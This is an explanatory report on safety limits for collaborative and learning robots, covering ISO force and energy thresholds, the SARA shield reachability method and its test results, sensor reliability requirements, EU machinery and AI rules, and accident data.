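Part 1 of ISO 10218, which covers the robot itself, now has a Class I for robots with moving parts of at most 10 kg, a maximum speed of 0.25 m/s and a maximum force of 50 N. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, point out that 50 N is below the pain limit for every body area in the Mainz study. However, it exceeds some people's pain thresholds. At the jaw muscle, nine in ten of the Mainz participants felt pain by 26 N.

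### What a passed test leaves out

A force test covers only the contacts the engineer chose to measure. This works reasonably well for a robot that repeats one program. A learned policy may approach the same shelf differently each time, so its most forceful contact may be one nobody measured.

The body data also have gaps. Behrens and colleagues warn that their limits hold only at the tested points, because sensitivity can vary within a small area of skin. Their medical advisers ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so its proposed limit is 1.2 times the limit for the temple. The participants in both studies were healthy adults, and DGUV cautions that the results do not readily transfer to sick people. ISO 10218 also covers only working adults in industrial workplaces, so it does not apply to care homes or family kitchens. Even for healthy adults, the limits are not settled.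 *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 men, found that pain began below the limits in ISO/TS 15066.

Sharp tools need separate treatment. ISO/TS 15066 prohibits sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, but many jobs need a blade or a screwdriver. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which edged tools damaged skin at loads within the ISO limits for clamping. ISO/PAS 5672 does not cover heat, electricity, chemicals, friction or shearing, so the installer has to address them in the wider risk assessment.

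None of these limits protects objects. In the previous section, a robot hand had to hold laboratory glassware with at most 2.5 N, a twentieth of the force a Class I robot may exert on a person. A robot can also pass every force test and still spill a bag of sweets.

### Reachability with contact limits

Thumm and colleagues use reachability analysis to cover contacts that nobody has measured. Their method, SARA shield, accepts actions from any controller, including a learned policy, and slows the robot before a contact could exceed an energy limit.

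In every control cycle, the shield does the following:

1. It plans one short step towards the policy's goal, followed by a braking manoeuvre that brings the robot to a stop.
2. It computes all the places that each robot link and each human body part could occupy during that time. If braking takes 0.25 s and a hand can move at 1.6 m/s, the hand could be anywhere within 0.4 m of its measured position, plus an allowance for measurement error and delay.
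3. Where a link and a body part could meet, it checks whether the robot could clamp the body part against a table, a wall or another link. It can rule out clamping if the gap is wider than the body part or the link is moving away.
4. It compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact.

If the plan passes, the robot takes the step. Otherwise it follows the braking manoeuvre from the last plan that passed. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a verified way to stop, as with the arm planners in the second section.

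The limits depend strongly on the shape of the tool. The table shows some of them in joules. The blunt limits come from the draft ISO standard, and the edge limits come mostly from experiments that used dew claws as a substitute for human skin.

| Body part | Blunt surface | Edge, body part clamped | Edge, body part free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
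| Face | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The robot's effective mass at one contact point was 4.26 kg. With that mass, an edge may approach a hand at 0.42 m/s if the hand is free to move, but at only 0.10 m/s if the edge could clamp it. The draft standard's simpler rule, which treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe, can allow too much energy. At 0.25 m/s, a mass of 4.26 kg carries 0.13 J, more than the limit for the face.

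The proof assumes that the system knows the person's pose with bounded error and delay, that it has a map of every fixed object that could trap someone, and that no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s, a figure from a machinery standard. Thumm and colleagues also assume that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact, so the proof counts only the robot's energy, even though a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg moving at 1.6 m/s carries 0.77 J. The proof covers the initial impact but not sustained clamping force, which needs a separate reaction to contact.

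To measure how much this protection reduces a robot's motion, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. They then simulated a robot moving through the same space under different safety methods. The table gives the results for a blunt gripper, as a share of the motion that a robot with no safety method completed.

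| Method | Motion completed | Proof under the stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 7% | yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% | no |
| Stop just before any possible contact | 59% | yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82% | yes |
| SARA shield | 93% | yes |

With a real robot and a person working beside it, the shield achieved 94 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the method that stops before any contact. Allowing slow contact therefore recovers most of the lost productivity. The benefit of recognising clamping is less clear for the blunt gripper. The listed blunt limits are the same for clamped and free contact, so they do not explain the rise from 82 to 93 per cent.

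Thumm and colleagues also made the robot collide with a certified measuring instrument, using four tool shapes and limits for five body parts. All 100 readings stayed within the limits. In 145 collisions with a pendulum, the energy transferred never exceeded the set maximum. The researchers entered the body part's position by hand for the instrument tests, so those results support the energy calculation but not the tracking of people.

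The experiments used a fixed pick-and-place path. An earlier version of the shield, in Thumm and Althoff's *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022), protected people from a learned policy by stopping the robot before any contact. The proof doesn't depend on where the actions come from, so it should also apply to the newer version, but a learned policy might make the robot brake more often than a fixed path does.

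### Cameras that perform a safety function

In these experiments, a motion-tracking system located the person. A workplace would more likely use laser scanners or depth cameras, and the proof would no longer hold if those sensors failed to detect a hand.

Robot standards set a minimum reliability for each safety function, such as stopping when someone comes too close. Ferraro and colleagues describe one accepted way for ordinary industrial robots to comply, which is to keep the rate of dangerous failures below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in about 2.3 million hours. Class I robots may meet a lower level. When several parts perform a function in series, the least reliable one limits the rating, so a camera that triggers the stop has to meet the same requirement as the brakes.

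Engineers calculate this rate of dangerous failures from component lifetimes, redundancy and self-monitoring. The calculation does not include cases where a neural network fails to detect a gloved hand while all its hardware is working. Demonstrating the same rate by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure.

### Learned components in European law

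The Machinery Directive of 2006 governs new robots in the European Union until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition of Part 2 of ISO 10218, describes the standard as one voluntary way to meet the Directive, with legal effect once the EU's Official Journal cites it.

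Under the new Regulation, manufacturers can still assess most machines themselves. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), an independent body must take part in assessing the exceptions. These include components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. Chambers adds that manufacturers of self-evolving machinery must log safety-related decisions and keep human intervention possible.

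The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment or also those whose training ends beforehand. It is therefore unclear whether a vision network whose weights are fixed, as they are in most deployed models, needs an independent assessment.

A second law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It removes machinery from the list of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, a system that follows the corresponding AI Act standards is presumed to meet the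 Regulation's AI requirements.

The omnibus also clarifies that an AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software for automation or convenience alone does not qualify, even inside a regulated machine. A learned policy that only picks up parts would not qualify, but a camera-based system that finds people so that the robot can slow down would. With a design like SARA shield, the policy could remain outside the safety function, but a neural network that supplies the person's position could not.

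Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the wait until 2028, arguing that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. It also warns that narrowing the definition of "safety component" further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking.

### Accident records

Accident data provide little evidence on whether the force limits work. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019 in which robots injured operators, 355 of them in manufacturing. This total covers industrial robots in general, not collaborative robots specifically. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites US data in which severe finger injuries, including amputations, were common in accidents with stationary robots,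 often because the robot had pinched or pinned someone. These injuries support the attention to clamping, but the data don't show how often robots that meet the limits injure people.

Calculating a failure rate would require the number of injuries, the number of hours people spent near such robots, and records of how each robot was set up. The same arm can work behind a fence in one factory and beside people in another, so the model name in an accident report does not show whether force limits were in use.
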